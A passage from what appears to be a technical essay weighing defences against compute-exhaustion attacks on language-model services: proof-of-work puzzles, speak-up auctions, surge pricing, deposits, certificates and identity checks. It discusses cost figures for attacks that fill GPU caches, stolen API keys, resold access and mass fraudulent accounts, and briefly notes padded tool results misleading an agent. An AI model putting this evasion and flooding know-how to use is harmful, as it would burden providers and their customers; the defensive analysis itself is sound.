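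Laurie (2004) concluded in a mailing-list message, *3. Proof-of-work analysis*, that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". The objection applies more to a company whose agents send a chatbot thousands of prompts an hour than to someone who sends 20 a day, because those agents resemble the bulk e-mail senders who would have suffered most under proof of work.

A model service could get round the objection by requiring a puzzle when someone opens an account, but not for each prompt. Gardner-Stephen, in *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange*, proposed requiring proof of work only for messages that a spam filter already suspects. Doing the same for prompts would need a filter that can recognise requests that take a lot of computation, but the plain-text prompts that Wang and colleagues used look ordinary.

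Puzzles also create some work for the server. *On Non Parallelizable Deterministic Client Puzzle Scheme with Batch Verification Modes* points out that attackers can send nonsense solutions, which the server has to check. This hardly matters for a model service, because checking a hash takes far less computation than even a short prefill.

### Sensors and crawlers

Solving puzzles would drain most battery-powered sensors too quickly. Suppose the coin-cell sensor from the earlier example draws 5 milliamperes while computing 10,000 hashes a second. The 20-bit puzzle that takes a laptop a tenth of a second would take the sensor 52 seconds and use as much charge as seven hours of normal operation. One puzzle an hour would cut its battery life from two and a half years to less than four months. A mains-powered gateway could solve puzzles for the sensor, but then the broker might as well trust the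 gateway and skip the puzzle.

Proof of work has had a large practical trial on the web since early 2025. Many sites installed Anubis, a free program by the developer Xe Iaso, to keep out crawlers that collect training data for AI models. It makes a visitor's browser solve a hash puzzle before the page loads. At first it seemed to work very well. In March 2025, the GNOME software project reported that only about 3% of 81,000 requests over two and a half hours passed the puzzle. By August, Codeberg, a German non-profit that hosts software projects, was reporting that crawlers had learned to solve it.

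Solving the puzzle had never been expensive. A common setting requires 65,536 attempts on average, which takes 13 milliseconds at 5 million hashes a second, and the pass is valid for a week. If renting a processor core costs 5 cents an hour, 5 cents buys about 270,000 passes. The early success probably came from blocking crawlers that could not run the puzzle's code. Sites could make the puzzle harder, but visitors with old phones would notice the delay long before a company with a data centre noticed the added expense.

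### A puzzle as expensive as an answer

The 32,768-token answer in the earlier estimate costs a provider about 5 cents in GPU time. A puzzle would have to occupy a rented processor core for an hour to cost the attacker as much. An ordinary answer of 400 tokens costs only about a hundredth of a cent, so the matching puzzle would take seven seconds.

The provider does not know in advance which of the two answers a prompt will produce. It could make the client solve another puzzle every few hundred tokens, so that only long answers require much computation from the client. But the long answer takes 18 minutes to write, and the client would need more than three processor cores running the whole time to keep up. Many desktop computers could do this, but a phone would have difficulty.

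Puzzles can also burden attackers less than these figures suggest. A botnet's operator uses other people's processors and electricity, and a GPU computes hashes far faster than a phone. Puzzles that need a lot of memory narrow the speed gap between machines, but the smallest devices don't have enough memory to solve them.

The main weakness of puzzles for a model service is that the provider receives nothing when a customer spends 5 cents of processor time solving one. If the provider charged the customer 5 cents instead, it could use the money to cover the cost of the GPUs. Puzzles therefore make most sense where a service accepts prompts from people without accounts, and even there they can slow only the cheapest floods.

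### Speak-up

In *DDoS Defense by Offense*, Walfish, Vutukuru and colleagues (2006) proposed having clients use bandwidth in exchange for service. Their system, speak-up, defends servers against requests that look legitimate but use up processor time or disk space. When the server is overloaded, speak-up prompts all clients to send more traffic. Walfish and colleagues assume that attackers are already using most of their upload bandwidth and so cannot send much more, while honest clients have plenty to spare.

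A front end in front of the server receives this extra traffic and holds an auction. Whenever the server can take another request, the front end admits the client that has sent the most data. If honest clients have a total upload bandwidth of $G$ and attackers have $B$, honest clients obtain roughly

$$\frac{G}{G+B}$$

of the server. With 10,000 users who can each send 2 megabits per second, $G$ is 20 gigabits per second. Against a botnet of the same size, they would get half the server, even if the bots had previously sent 100 times as many requests. Against the record flood of 31.4 terabits per second, they would get 0.06%.

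Speak-up decides which clients to serve by having them send more traffic, so it also requires a link large enough to carry all of that traffic. A factory with a 20-megabit connection cannot carry it, and a sensor would drain its battery by transmitting more.

Speak-up assumes that attackers are already using most of their bandwidth, which is not true of compute-exhaustion attacks. Ten short prompts a minute use almost no bandwidth, so the attacker has as much to spare as anyone else. Speak-up would still force the attacker to use that spare bandwidth. Walfish and colleagues also describe a version for unequal requests, which holds a new auction for each slice of the server's time, so an attacker would have to keep sending extra traffic to get a long answer. But a request that loses an auction has to wait, and on a GPU its KV cache would occupy memory meanwhile or have to be moved elsewhere.

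### Money, peak prices and deposits

Charging per model token makes an attacker with their own account pay for the computation, but not for other customers' delay. A provider could add a surcharge that rises with utilisation. The table uses the single-queue model, a request that takes ten seconds to serve, and an assumed value of $1 for each hour that a customer waits:

| Utilisation | Total delay to other customers | Surcharge that covers it |
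|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 seconds | 0.6 cents |
| 90% | 15 minutes | 25 cents |
| 99% | 27.5 hours | $27.50 |

At 99% utilisation, an attack would be extremely expensive, but so would everyone else's work. An attacker who pushed utilisation from 90% to 99% would raise the surcharge for all customers about a hundredfold, turning a slow service into a denial of wallet. Customers could set a maximum price, but they would get no answers when the price exceeded it.

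Prices set by a timetable avoid this problem because an attacker cannot change them. For part of 2025, DeepSeek charged up to 75% less during China's night-time hours. Such prices move flexible work away from the busiest hours, which leaves more spare capacity to absorb an attack, but they do not change in response to one.

The surcharge also has to be based on the right resource. The Fill and Squeeze prompts did great harm at little cost because they kept the KV cache nearly full. Charging for memory held over time would make such prompts more expensive than per-token pricing does. It would also raise the bill for legitimate users, such as a lawyer who needs a long comparison of two contracts.

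With a deposit, a customer pays in advance and loses the money only if the provider finds abuse. If the deposit is $D$ and the provider catches a fraction $q$ of hostile accounts, each such account costs the attacker an average of

$$qD.$$

If a provider took a $20 deposit for each account and detected 50% of attackers' accounts, an account that otherwise costs 10 cents to create would cost an attacker $10 more on average. Honest customers would get the deposit back unless the provider mistook them for attackers, so they would need a way to appeal. People without a bank card would need another way to pay.

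Payment deters spammers because each message earns them very little, but someone who wants to take a competitor offline may have a budget for it. People did pay to rent parts of the Aisuru botnet. By the earlier estimate, $1,000 would keep the cache of one eight-GPU server full of long answers for nearly three days. That is a serious problem for a company with two such servers and a minor one for a provider with thousands.

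### Stolen keys and resold access

None of these prices deters an attacker who doesn't pay it. If the attacker uses a stolen key, the key's owner is billed, and a higher price only increases the owner's loss.

The security company Sysdig calls the theft of model access "LLMjacking". Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) describes attackers who use stolen cloud credentials to run models on Amazon Bedrock at the victim's expense. Its researchers recorded more than 85,000 requests over several months, 61,000 of them within three hours on 11 July 2024. Some attackers activated models that the victim had never enabled, and some switched off logging of their prompts.

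Sysdig estimated that a victim could lose more than $100,000 a day with the most expensive models of the time. Such estimates assume that nobody intervenes, and Sysdig calls its earlier figure of $46,000 a day a modelled worst case. But Sysdig (2024) also reported a real bill that grew faster than either estimate. The victim owed $30,000 after three hours, a rate of $240,000 a day.

More recent thefts have been faster still. *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* (Shivam, 2026) describes a case from the security company CrowdStrike in which an attacker made nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes. An account limit of 4,000 requests a minute would have refused more than 90% of them. Such limits can therefore protect the provider's servers even when a key is stolen, though the thief may use up the owner's quota.

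Thieves can resell stolen access instead of using it themselves. Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes a campaign that targeted companies' poorly protected AI systems and resold access to them through an online marketplace. Researchers at Pillar Security counted about 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also treats resellers as an established source of access. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), it warns of attacks that use AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

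None of this is evidence of prompt floods. The attackers in the NCSC's warning used models to break into other organisations, and about 95% of the prompts that Sysdig examined in 2024 were for role-play. Thieves who want free conversations or a resale business need the service to keep working. But because some of them sell stolen keys, someone who wants to overload the service could buy valid keys instead of stealing them.

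### Thousands of accounts

An attacker can also open new accounts. The best evidence comes from distillation campaigns, in which someone collects a model's outputs to train another model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to obtain more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. One proxy network, a service that resells access, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security.

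In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract the hidden reasoning of its models. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and that the number of users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. OpenAI attributed a core part of the activity to people working for the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but did not publish its evidence and said it was unclear whether all the activity was connected.

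The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over those two days. No practical per-account limit would have stopped them. OpenAI noticed the campaign because the prompts followed a similar pattern.

These campaigns aimed to copy models, so they show only that someone can gather that many accounts. But if 15,000 accounts each requested one answer of 32,768 tokens from the 70-billion-parameter model at the same time, the answers would fill the caches of about 160 eight-GPU servers. At $1.50 per million tokens, the attacker would pay about $740.

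Anthropic found identical patterns of use, shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts that it attributed to DeepSeek. A provider that uses such signs to link accounts can apply one quota to the whole group. This restores much of the protection that a memory quota or a fair scheduler loses when an attacker has many accounts. However, the proxy network mixed its distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and a wrong link could make two honest companies share one quota.

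Both companies also made it harder to open accounts. OpenAI improved its sign-up controls, and Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes fraudsters used most.

### Device certificates

An IoT operator can solve much of this problem before the network opens. A factory installing 2,000 sensors can give each one a certificate, a digitally signed record that links the sensor to a cryptographic key. The broker then accepts only sensors that prove they hold their keys. An attacker cannot guess a key the way the Mirai botnet's operators guessed passwords, or add a fake sensor to the network.

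A hijacked sensor still has a valid certificate, so the broker also needs a limit for each device. Someone who opens an unattended sensor may be able to copy its key, but that gives the attacker only one identity, and the operator can revoke that certificate without disturbing the other 1,999 sensors. The main extra work for the sensor is the cryptographic handshake.

A model provider can similarly accept a business customer's key only from that company's servers, or issue keys that expire after an hour. Either measure makes stolen keys much less useful to a reseller, but neither stops a padded tool result from misleading the company's own agent. Neither helps with the public, because a consumer service is meant to attract strangers, while the factory's operator knows all of its sensors in advance.

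### Identity checks

The provider can ask individuals for an e-mail address, a phone number, a payment card or an identity document. An e-mail address costs almost nothing, and criminals can rent phone numbers in bulk. Documents are harder to collect. In 2025, OpenAI began requiring some organisations to provide a government-issued identity document before using certain advanced models. Each document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. Under that rule, an attacker would need 15,000 documents to verify 15,000 accounts. Criminals trade in copied documents, but needing one for each account would raise the price of an account from cents to dollars.

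Identity checks would reduce honest users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illness, debt and politics, and a verified account connects those questions to a legal name. Stored identity documents can also leak. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said attackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' IDs from a contractor. Strict checks would also exclude people without suitable documents, and the World Bank estimates that roughly 800 million people have no official proof of identity.

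Cryptography can let a service limit each person's use without learning who sent which prompt. In Privacy Pass, which the IETF standardised in 2024, one organisation checks the user and signs a batch of digital passes without seeing their contents. The user later hands a pass to the service, which can verify the signature but cannot tell who received the pass. If each person gets 100 passes a day, an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts. Each pass would have to cover a fixed amount of computation rather than one prompt, because a limit on the number of prompts does not limit how much computation each one uses. The service also could not tell who had sent a hostile prompt, so it could not keep that person's deposit or ban them.

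A provider can avoid demanding documents from everyone by setting each user's limits according to how much identification they provide. Someone without an account might get answers of up to 2,000 tokens, at low priority and with a small share of the cache. A user who adds a payment card could get longer answers, and a verified company could reserve capacity. During an attack, the provider would slow or close the anonymous tier first, so the users who most need anonymity would be the first to lose access.
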